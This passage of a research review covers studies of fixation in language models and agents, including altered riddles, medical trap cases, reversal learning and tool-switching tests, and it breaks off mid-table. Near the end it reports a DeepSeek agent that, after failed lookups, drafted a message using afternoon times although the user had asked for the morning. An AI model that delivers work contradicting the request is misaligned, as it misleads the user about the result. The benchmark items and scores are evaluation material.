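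The experienced agents had largely stopped checking the documentation before their first attempt, searching it in at most 6% of runs. Agents without experience searched it first in every run when only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. The failures also became more common as the number of earlier tasks increased.

Xu and colleagues found that replacing the agent's own work with a history written by researchers could change the result. Including one checking step in such a history removed most of the harm, because the agents copied the check as well as the request. The size of an effect in a benchmark like MemTrapBench may therefore depend on incidental details of the practice answers.

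### Conversational inertia

Agents may also imitate their own earlier turns while working on a single task. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied this tendency using attention, the weights a model gives to earlier pieces of text when it produces the next one. They found that models gave unusually high weight to text at about the same position in earlier replies, for example to text around the tenth position when producing the tenth piece of a new reply. Their measure of inertia adds up this attention within five positions on either side of the matching position. As conversations grew longer, attention to the agent's own replies increased, while attention to the user's messages stayed fairly stable.

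Wan and colleagues then tested three models on eight tasks, including mazes, online shopping and crafting. They compared keeping the full history, keeping only the last six rounds, and using a method they call Clip Context, which lets the history grow to twelve rounds and then deletes all but the latest.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Clip Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
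| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Average scores were lowest with the full history, although GPT-4o-mini did better with it on the shopping task and a household task. Length alone does not explain all the differences, because Clip Context and the six-round window supplied about the same amount of history on average.

A maze experiment tested the influence of earlier moves more directly. All agents started from the same position, but their histories contained either four useful moves or a pointless loop of right, left, right, left. After the loop, agents with a six-round window scored 3.1, compared with 32.8 for those using Clip Context. The window dropped the planted moves after a few steps, but the bad pattern persisted, presumably because the agents had repeated it and the window now contained their own repetitions. Removing such a habit would therefore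 require deleting the behaviour it produced as well as the original examples.

The planted loop in the maze had never worked, and the experiment had no comparison group without a history, so the result is not quite an Einstellung effect. It does show that a pattern can influence an agent without having succeeded earlier. The proposed cause is that models, which learn from examples in their context, treat their own past replies as examples to follow. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their attention measurements do not prove this.

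Their other remedy, Context Preference Learning, changes the weights. For the same situation, the model chooses one action with a short history and another with a long one. Training then makes the short-history action more likely by lowering the loss

L = −log σ(β[r(a_short) − r(a_long)]).

Here r(a) is the logarithm of how much more likely action a has become, given the short history, than it was under the original model. The constant β controls the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The method rests on the assumption that an action chosen with less history contains less imitation, so it needs no reward from the task. It cut the attention measure by about 11% in Qwen3-8B and raised that model's average score with Clip Context from 68.9 to 72.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, that score rose by only 0.6 points.

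*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that carryover between turns was strongest for refusals and weakest for invented facts, and that it disappeared in inconsistent conversations. A practice phase that jumps between subjects might therefore produce less fixation than a series of similar problems.

An external memory that stores only successes can make the problem worse. The agent in *AdaMEM* (2026) retrieves successful past attempts and decides when to replace its strategy. It sometimes attributed its plan's failure to incomplete exploration and kept following the plan until it ran out of steps.

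### Overriding a convention from training

In some tests, the model must overcome a habit that comes mostly from training. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 "procedural memory" items, many of which give the model a rule that conflicts with a familiar convention. In one, the model must write a command with the destination before the source, reversing the usual order. The model sees the rule and one to three examples, then 10 to 15 turns of related but misleading material, and then gets one attempt at a new case.

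The best of 17 models, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 76.7%, and the weakest scored 46.7%. All five human participants, doctoral students in computer science, scored 100%. A model's wrong answer may come from the old convention, or the model may have lost track of the new rule during the intervening turns. To identify interference, a scorer would need to count how many errors matched the old convention.

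Another set of items tested whether models changed their behaviour after seeing examples of good or bad outcomes. Models adopted a preferred option in 75.0% of cases but avoided a discouraged one in only 17.6%. Qin and colleagues interpret the gap as a weakness at suppressing behaviour, but the two groups contain different tasks. Models avoided jargon after a user seemed confused in 4% of cases and chose a preferred directory in 72%, but avoiding jargon requires a more open-ended judgement. A fairer comparison would use the same pair of options and vary only whether the examples encouraged one or discouraged the other.

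## Tests that alter familiar problems without a practice phase

Some researchers use a *matched-pair design*, which has no practice phase. They take a well-known problem, change a detail so that the answer is different, and give a model both versions. If the model solves the original but gives the same answer to the altered version, it has probably relied on something it learned in training.

An altered copy of a familiar problem usually resembles an extinction problem, except that the experimenter did not create the habit. The design can therefore show whether a model defaults to a method it learned in training, but it cannot measure the effect of practice.

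### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the answer is simply that Monday follows Sunday. The idea comes from the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who found that models reported illusions in pictures that resembled optical illusions but contained none.

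The researchers gave each of nine models all 60 riddles ten times, in separate conversations, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers and recorded whether each reflected a literal reading of the riddle or a search for a trick. A person who marked 240 of the responses mostly agreed with Claude's marking. The researchers also tested 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool, who each answered three real and three altered riddles on paper.

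| Solver | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Real riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
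| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

The models did much better on the real riddles, and the people did much better on the altered ones. When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time, which fits the habit the researchers suspected. People's errors on the real riddles were less uniform, with 57.6% coming from taking the riddle literally. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception among the models; the other eight averaged about 46% on the altered riddles.

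### Memory of the original riddles

The last column of the table comes from a memorisation check. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. All nine models could complete the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but there were other riddles that none of them could complete.

The models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the original riddles. With only nine models, this could mean that stronger models are better at both. A second analysis is more informative because it looked at individual riddles and adjusted for differences in overall scores between models and between riddles. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered copy were 24% lower. At those lower odds,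 a model that would otherwise solve an altered riddle half the time would solve it about 43% of the time.

Remembering the original riddle therefore seems to cause some of the errors. It does not make them inevitable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and solved far more of the altered ones.

### Problems with the riddle comparison

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks because most participants probably had no remembered answer to mislead them. The researchers excluded eight answers because the participant already knew the riddle, and the low scores on real riddles suggest that most of the remaining answers came from people who did not know the solution. A closer comparison would first teach people the original riddles and then give them the altered versions.

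The scoring also mixes two kinds of problem, because the trick answer is wrong for some altered riddles but still valid for others. For example, the cowboy's horse could be called Sunday even if he leaves on Monday. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle, but the main results count these valid trick answers as correct too. Such a riddle is like a critical problem in that both answers are correct, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model answered from habit. The models gave trick answers to 49.7% of the altered riddles, compared with 11.6% for people. Accepting only the planned answers produced the same overall pattern.

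In ordinary conversation, someone who asks "How is this possible?" usually thinks there is something to explain. A model might also guess that the user had misremembered a famous riddle. Fascendini and colleagues reply that even if it is reasonable to look for a trick, the models are still responding to the form of the question instead of checking whether it needs one. The human results partly support this reply, since people saw the same wording and usually answered literally. But people who did not know the original riddle had no reason to suspect a misquotation.

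Fascendini and colleagues state that *extended reasoning*, in which a model writes out long working before it answers, was off for all nine models. However, they explicitly disabled it only for Qwen3.5 and left the others on their default settings. If any of those defaults allowed some reasoning, the differences between models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro's large lead, would be hard to interpret.

### When longer reasoning makes the error worse

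*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 164 altered versions of competition mathematics problems and classic puzzles, and found that more reasoning did not help most of the models. One puzzle changed the story behind the Fibonacci sequence, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month, by making the rabbits permanently infertile, so that their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected this answer as too trivial, read "permanently" as "temporarily" and calculated the usual sequence.

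Four of the models could answer with or without extended reasoning, which allows a comparison within the same model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without extended reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Altered AIME problems | Altered MATH500 problems | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 → 29.6 | 47.1 → 30.6 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 → 20.8 | 53.5 → 23.3 | 64.5 → 38.0 |
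| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 → 46.1 | 49.8 → 48.0 | 65.9 → 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 → 46.7 | 36.0 → 32.0 | 73.3 → 52.8 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a standard set of test problems. Accuracy fell in all twelve comparisons, though some drops were too small to matter. It fell most for the two Qwen models.

Jang and colleagues wanted to separate models that misread the altered condition from models that read it and then disregarded it. They had another model check the opening of each answer for signs that the tested model had read the condition correctly. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning passed this check 96% of the time, but only 38% of the passing answers were correct. Without extended reasoning, it passed 84% of the time, and 74% of the passing answers were correct. Misreading therefore explains little of the loss on the puzzles.

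The researchers also estimated how much of a model's working followed the old solution. They split the working into p paragraphs and compared each one with a written solution to the original problem and a written solution to the altered one. Their *contamination ratio* is the fraction of paragraphs that were more similar to the original solution:

contamination = (1/p) × (number of paragraphs closer to the original solution).

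If 12 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 0.6. Accuracy changed little until the ratio reached about 0.4 and then dropped sharply. In wrong answers, the ratio tended to rise as the working went on, so the models often started on the new solution and then drifted back to the familiar one. The measure relies on similar wording, so it can miscount a paragraph that mentions the old method only to reject it. It is still more useful here than accuracy alone because it gives some indication of which method a model was following.

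Jang and colleagues described three ways models disregarded the altered condition. Some reinterpreted a plain statement until it fitted the familiar problem. Others attributed the wording to a typing or translation error by the user. One model, for example, treated the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi as a mistake. The rest used only part of the instructions. To discourage this, the researchers added hints telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no errors and that it should follow the instructions. The best hint raised its accuracy from 29.6% to 42.7% on the altered AIME problems and from 30.6% to 40.5% on the altered MATH500 problems, still far below its scores of 73% and 86% on the originals. Mistaking alterations for typing errors may therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

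Stopping the model's reasoning early helped more on the altered AIME problems. With a limit of 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), Qwen3-32B scored 51.5% on these problems, while its score on the originals fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. Many of the altered problems evidently needed little reasoning, and the model did worse when it had enough tokens to return to a longer solution. Time pressure had the opposite effect on Luchins's participants.

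The models tested date from early 2025, so the results don't show whether extended reasoning has the same effect on current ones. Even in this study, extended reasoning was not always harmful. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, solved 38% of the altered puzzles, compared with 30% for its predecessor.

### Medical cases with one changed clue

A doctor can make a similar error by recognising a common illness and overlooking the detail that points to another. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of written cases, covering 49 diseases, to test whether models make this error. They cite *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) as earlier evidence that models fall back on statistical shortcuts in medicine.

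Each pair has a control case and a "trap" case. In both cases of one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain, trouble breathing, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen, and a relative has had a collapsed lung. Only the man's own medical history differs. In the control case he has had a collapsed lung, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap case he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs, and the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs.

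Chen and colleagues define the Einstellung effect for a single pair. Let f be the model's diagnosis, x_c the control case, x_t the trap case and y_c the correct diagnosis for the control. The model shows the effect if

f(x_c) = y_c and f(x_t) = y_c.

In words, it gets the control right and then repeats that diagnosis for the trap, where it is wrong. The *bias trap rate* is the proportion of traps that produce this error, counting only pairs where the model got the control right:

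bias trap rate = (control right, same diagnosis repeated for the trap) ÷ (control right).

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 controls right. On the 50 matching traps, it repeats the control diagnosis 25 times, gives the correct new diagnosis 15 times and names a third disease 10 times. Its bias trap rate is 25/50, or 50%. The other 10 wrong answers do not count as Einstellung.

The researchers tested fifteen models and two systems in which several AI agents work on a case together. Bias trap rates ranged from 37% to 66%. The next table shows six of the models. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures. Like the trap rate, they cover only pairs where the model got the control right.

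| Model | Controls right | Both cases right | Bias trap rate | Trap right | Third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 20% | 19% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 29% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 21% | 42% |

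### Whether stronger models are more easily trapped

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are no less vulnerable, and can be more so, because they have learned the usual patterns so well that they overlook evidence against those patterns. The high trap rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear to support this.

The last two columns of the table weaken the case. GPT-5 repeated the control diagnosis more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Qwen3-32B, but all three got about 29% of the traps right. Claude and Qwen had lower bias trap rates because they named a third disease more often. Lingshu-7B had the lowest bias trap rate, but it got only 21% of the traps right and named a third disease for 42%. A model can therefore have a lower bias trap rate because its mistakes are more varied. The figures do support a weaker claim that greater diagnostic ability brought no clear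 improvement on the traps, at least among these models, which are now well behind the best.

The way the researchers chose cases creates another difficulty. They kept only cases where the source dataset gave the correct disease and its main rival probabilities that differed by less than 0.5%, so that models could not succeed by picking the more common disease. But with such a small gap, the control case may not clearly favour its official answer, which could help explain why no model got many more than half of the controls right. A model may get a control right because it leans towards that disease, and the trap rate counts only pairs with a correct control answer. Some of the repeated diagnoses may therefore reflect a general preference for one disease over the other. Using each of the two diseases as the control in turn would help reveal such a preference.

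The answers to the traps are also uncertain. A past blood clot makes an embolism more likely, but it does not rule out a collapsed lung, especially in a smoker whose relatives have had one. The model has to name one disease without the scan a doctor would order.

GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro screened the traps, and at least two of them had to agree that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. All three were also tested. They approved traps when given the intended answer but rarely produced that answer themselves. Perhaps they could interpret the clue once it was pointed out, as the Einstellung explanation predicts. They may also have approved suggested diagnoses too easily.

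Four doctors reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid, which is better evidence that the cases make medical sense. However, the doctors were given the answers. Chen and colleagues report no test in which doctors diagnosed the cases without them, so there is no human bias trap rate to compare with the models' rates.

Their analysis of written reasoning serves a similar purpose to the eye tracking of chess players. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, the model never mentioned the changed clue. In the others, it mentioned the clue but either considered it too little or explained it away. GPT-5 itself sorted the errors into these categories, though human experts checked a subset.

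The researchers also built a system around Qwen3-32B that looks for evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. It raised the share of controls answered correctly from 40% to 69% and lowered the trap rate from 43% to 34%. Among pairs whose control was answered correctly, the share of traps answered correctly rose only from about 29% to 35%. The system had learned from 853 cases made by the same process as the test cases, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that kind of case.

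### From 2023 to late 2026

An early study of this kind used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, where contestants sort sixteen words into four groups of four. Some words are red herrings that seem to belong to more than one group, such as "Gala", which can be an apple or a swimming event. Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, found that GPT-4 solved at most 7 of 494 puzzles, while the show's contestants solved 285.

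To test whether the red herrings were responsible, the researchers swapped groups between puzzles, which broke up most of the deliberate overlaps. GPT-4's best result rose to 68. This is reasonable evidence that the overlaps made the puzzles harder. But GPT-4 still failed most of the puzzles, so it must have had other difficulties, such as not knowing British cultural references. On a third set, built from dictionary categories and synonyms, it solved up to 471. That increase is weaker evidence about the red herrings because those groups were also much easier to recognise. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

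Recent models make far fewer mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the consistency measure, with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

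These results do not directly update the riddle study. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions instead of altering famous ones, so a model has no memorised original to rely on. They also kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in a few tries, which makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where a model may simply have failed to see something.

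Part of the exam comes close to testing training defaults. In one category, models must follow instructions that go against their natural output, and in another they must manipulate symbols by a rule while ignoring what the symbols mean. The overall scores suggest that such failures have become uncommon in the best models. Rerunning the 30 altered riddles on those models would test this more directly.

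### Whether to call these failures Einstellung

There is a good case for using the term Einstellung here. In all these studies the suspected cause is past experience, and in the riddle study better memory of the original was associated with more errors on the copy. Psychologists also apply the term to habits people formed before an experiment, as Bilalić and colleagues did with their chess players.

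The chess study, however, had comparisons that the matched-pair studies lack. The same experts found the shorter mate once the familiar one no longer worked, so they were able to see it. A model that fails an altered problem may have been unable to solve it for reasons unrelated to the familiar method. That is unlikely for the cowboy riddle, whose answer is that Monday follows Sunday. It is a serious possibility for the medical cases, since even the best models got barely half of the controls right.

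A third version of each problem would help separate the two explanations if it required the same reasoning as the altered copy but did not resemble the famous original. For the cowboy riddle, a tester could ask how a lorry driver can reach a depot on Sunday, sleep there one night and leave on Monday. If a model answers this correctly but answers the altered riddle with "the horse is called Sunday", it has the necessary ability, and the resemblance to the original riddle probably misled it.

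Even then, the result would show only a training default, because nobody has compared the model with one that had not seen the original riddles. Researchers could use training in place of a practice phase by training two copies of a small model on the same text, but including the original riddles for only one of them. If that copy did worse on the altered versions, the difference would measure the effect of having seen the originals.

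## Experiments in which the rewarded choice changes without notice

In some experiments, the researcher tells the model after every choice whether it succeeded, lets it settle on a choice that works, and then changes which choice works without telling it. These experiments measure how a model responds to evidence that its method has failed. Altered riddles don't provide that evidence, because the model answers once and gets no sign that its answer was wrong.

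### Reversal learning and card sorting

In *reversal learning*, a player chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which is rewarded more often, and at some point the experimenter swaps the odds. In the Wisconsin card-sorting task, the sorting rule changes instead, and the feedback is normally accurate on every trial.

Two rates describe how a player uses feedback. *Win-stay* is how often the player repeats a choice after a success, and *lose-shift* is how often the player changes it after a failure. In this invented example, a player chooses between planets E and V, and the better planet changes after trial 3.

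| Trial | Better planet | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | E | win |
| 2 | E | E | loss |
| 3 | E | E | win |
| 4 | V | E | loss |
| 5 | V | E | loss |
| 6 | V | V | win |
| 7 | V | V | win |

The player stayed after all three wins that were followed by another trial, so win-stay is 100%. The player switched after one of the three losses, so lose-shift is 33%. Choosing E on trial 4 was not a perseverative error, because it was the first choice after the change. Choosing E again on trial 5 was a perseverative error by the usual definition, though E had also lost on trial 2, when it was still the better planet.

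The old choice is no longer rewarded after the change, so these trials resemble a series of Luchins's extinction problems. They include no critical problem, so they can't show whether a model would give up a clumsy method that still works. But they can show how many times a model fails before it switches, which a single extinction problem can't.

### Weak responses to losses

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 play a game in which each visit to one of two planets won or lost 100 gold coins. Visits to the better planet won 80% of the time and visits to the other won 20%, but in some stretches the chance was 50% for both. The odds changed once a model had picked the target planet in at least seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials if it had not.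 The prompt included all earlier choices and results, and a warning that the better planet might change several times. The model had to reply with a single letter.

Each model played 200 games of 250 trials with the three sets of odds in a fixed order, and 200 with the order random.

| Player | Order of odds | Lose-shift | Trials before leaving the old planet | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 4% | 19.6 | 84 |
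| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 24% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People (reference data) | – | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

All three models chose the same planet again after more than 93% of wins, but they switched after losses much less often than people did. Gemini still won about as often as people when the order was random, and Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that high winnings can hide rigid choices.

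The two planets' chances of winning always average 50%, so a player choosing at random would win about 125 of 250 trials. Even people did only slightly better than that, probably because the odds change soon after a player finds the better planet. Total wins are therefore a poor measure of flexibility in this game, though DeepSeek's 84 wins were far fewer than guessing would produce.

DeepSeek averaged 20 and 27 trials before leaving the old planet, but one set of odds lasts at most 16 trials. These averages must therefore include trials after the odds changed again, and some of those changes may have made the old planet the better one. With a random order, the odds can also go from favouring E to a tie and back to favouring E. The published definition then counts staying with E as perseveration, although E is the right choice. About a quarter of the stretches with a better planet would follow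 this pattern. Unless the researchers excluded them, they could help explain why the random order appeared to increase perseveration while also increasing wins.

A low lose-shift rate can be sensible when even the better planet loses one visit in five. Suppose a player thinks there is a 10% chance that the odds have just reversed, and then loses on the favoured planet. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reversal becomes

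(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

The player should still stay, but after a second loss the probability is 0.64 and the player should leave. By this rough calculation, people may have changed too readily, but DeepSeek changed far too rarely, about once in 25 losses, when the odds last 16 trials at most.

### Two ways to be slow to change

To look for the cause, the researchers fitted a simple learning equation to the choices. It gives each planet a value Q and updates the chosen planet's value after each result r, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

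Q ← Q + η(r − Q).

The learning rate η sets how far the value moves towards the latest result, with separate rates for wins and losses. The probability of choosing E is σ(β(Q_E − Q_V)), where σ again maps any number to one between 0 and 1. With a high β, the player nearly always picks the planet with the higher value, even when the difference is small.

Suppose E has a value of 0.8 and V a value of 0, and the player visits E and loses. The next table applies to this case the rates fitted to the fixed-order games and those fitted to the human data.

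| Player | Learning rate for losses | β | New value of E | Chance of choosing E again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.026 | 3.3 | 0.75 | 93% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.260 | 7.4 | 0.33 | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.117 | 5.9 | 0.59 | 97% |
| People | 0.755 | 1.3 | −0.56 | 32% |

DeepSeek and Gemini are about equally likely to stay, but for different reasons. DeepSeek barely lowers its estimate of E, while Gemini lowers it a good deal but still acts on the small advantage that remains. These numbers depend on the equation. When the researchers also let each result change the value of the planet not chosen, Gemini's learning rate for losses fell from 0.26 to 0.14.

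The tendency to stay also appears when the odds never change. In the earlier study *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 a *bandit* task, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The options were two planets, X and Y, and each game had 100 trials. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models almost always began with X. At the setting that made their output most predictable, they then chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games.

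The fitted learning rates were 0.09 to 0.22 with equal rewards and 0.17 to 0.33 when one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. At a rate of 0.1, each result moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that result. The value corresponding to β was almost always 5, the highest the researchers allowed, so its true size is unknown. The equation also had no term for simply repeating the last choice, and a high β may have compensated for its absence.

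This rigidity did little to reduce the models' rewards. With equal payoffs, a player loses nothing by always visiting the same planet. With unequal payoffs, the best average was 74 rewards, close to the 75 or so that a player would get by always choosing the better planet. The bandit results show a strong tendency to repeat choices, which becomes a handicap only if the odds change.

### Better results in card sorting

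Models have done much better at card sorting. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds. The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row, and the players knew it could change but not when or how. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well.

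The four models that beat people made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people and DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite. This is weaker evidence of rigidity than it seems, because the models may simply have made few other mistakes. Li and colleagues count an error as perseverative if the player applies an old rule after a change. That seems to include the first error after each change, which no player can avoid, so even a player who made no other mistakes would have only perseverative errors.

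Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used a measure that avoids this problem. Their perseverative response rate is

(turns using a rule that feedback has ruled out since the last change) ÷ (turns when feedback has ruled out at least one rule).

This leaves out the first error after a change. The study tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and eleven people. When the cards were described in words, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. When shown pictures of the cards, some weaker models returned to rules that feedback had ruled out and stopped using correct rules they had already found. Models generally did worse with pictures than with words, so some of these errors may have come from misreading the cards.

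Accurate feedback makes card sorting easier in one respect, because a single "incorrect" rules out the current rule and the player doesn't have to decide whether a failure was bad luck. In the equation Li and colleagues fitted to the choices, all five models were more sensitive to negative feedback than people were, the reverse of the result with the two planets.

### Learning a full reversal from one error

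A flexible player may also use one error to correct choices it has not yet retried. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested this with four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". The player had to learn whether the correct response to each word was left or right. Every 15 to 32 trials, all four answers reversed without notice. A player that recognises the reversal can correct the other three answers after a single error, while one that learns each word separately must get all four wrong first.

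In some sessions, models made most of the switch after a single failure. Their accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial after a change, then rose to about 80% on the next new word, compared with more than 90% for people.

But those figures come only from sessions that the researchers classed as showing inference, and a session qualified by having above-chance accuracy on that same second word, so the high accuracy is partly a result of the selection. Before any extra training, only 16.2% of sessions with the open-weight models, which anyone can download, met the standard. Accuracy on the second word across the sessions with those models was about 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models qualified more often, and further training on sequences from the same task raised the share of qualifying sessions to 76.1%.

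The history shown to the open-weight models may also have made switching easier. After each trial, Zeng and Wang added the correct response to the record, even if the model had chosen the other one, so the model's errors never appeared in its context. But in the planet game, the record could contain a long run of the model's own visits to E, and the model might continue that pattern. This resembles the conversational inertia that Wan and colleagues measured.

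### When an agent's tools silently stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that choose between tools. Psychologists use *set-shifting* to mean moving from one rule or method to another, and a *harness* is the software that gives a model its tools and records its work.

In the main task, a user repeatedly asked the agent to find a meeting time and draft a message about it. The agent had three groups of five tools for looking up free times. All fifteen took the same inputs and did the same job, but they had different names and descriptions. Only one group worked at any time, and calls to the other two returned a bare failure message.

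Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways:

- **Return:** group A started working again in place of B.
- **New group:** group C, which had never worked before, replaced B.
- **Control:** group B kept working.

After another 25 turns, Ye split the two changed branches into three again, for nine endpoints in total. The branches start from the same saved session, so they have identical histories up to the split.

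The main score, called set-shifting accuracy, multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K.

Here s_k is the share of look-up calls that went to the working group in the period after the kth scheduled change point. If 80% of calls go to the working group in one period and 50% in the next, Φ is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Ye also recorded how often the agent completed the task. Completion required at least one call to the working group, all the necessary supporting calls and no forbidden actions, such as sending the message.

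The next table compares the three branches after the first split, using 16 runs for each model.

| Model | Calls to working group: control | Return to A | New group C | Turns completed: control | Return to A | New group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 52% | 25% | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 53% | 40% | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 74% | 23% | 80% | 74% | 39% |
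| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% | 82% | 17% | 100% | 99% | 60% |

### Why GPT-5.5 scored low

GPT-5.5 had a Φ of 0.27 after the return to A, although it completed every turn. The score is low because GPT-5.5 usually called tools from other groups as well as from the working one. An agent that makes one useful call and one failed call on every turn has a share of 0.5, so its Φ is 0.25 after two periods and 0.125 after three, even if it completes every task.

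GPT-5.5 scored almost exactly the same in the control, where B kept working (0.28), so its score after the change to C was not due to a failure to adapt. The change still lowered its completion by 11 percentage points compared with the control. Completion fell by 28 points for DeepSeek, 41 for Gemini and 40 for MiMo. These differences measure the harm from a change better than Φ alone.

The extra calls also depended on how the tools were described. In a cloud-storage task with five groups, GPT-5.5 called all five per turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but only about one per turn when they appeared as rival providers.

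Some of the failures look like perseveration. DeepSeek had settled on group B before the change in 12 of its 16 runs, and Gemini in 10. In those runs, DeepSeek agents went back to B every time they failed to use C, and Gemini agents did so 93% of the time. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so perseveration on B can't explain most of its failures.

In one DeepSeek run, the agent used group A from the start and ignored both the change to B and the change to C. After two failed calls, it wrote "All failed" and drafted a message using afternoon times from a time-zone tool, though the user had asked for the morning. Because the agent could produce an answer without a working look-up tool, it may have had less reason to search for one.

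Clearer error messages did not help much. Ye reran one path with an error message describing the failed tool as temporarily unavailable. Φ was 0.05 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.06 before, and DeepSeek's average barely changed. These reruns used only five and four sessions, respectively, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

### What the adaptive prompt changed

Ye also tried instructing agents to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded, switch to another group as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. The last two columns below show how often agents failed to call the working group at all after a change to C.

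| Model | Φ without prompt | Φ with prompt | Working group missed: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
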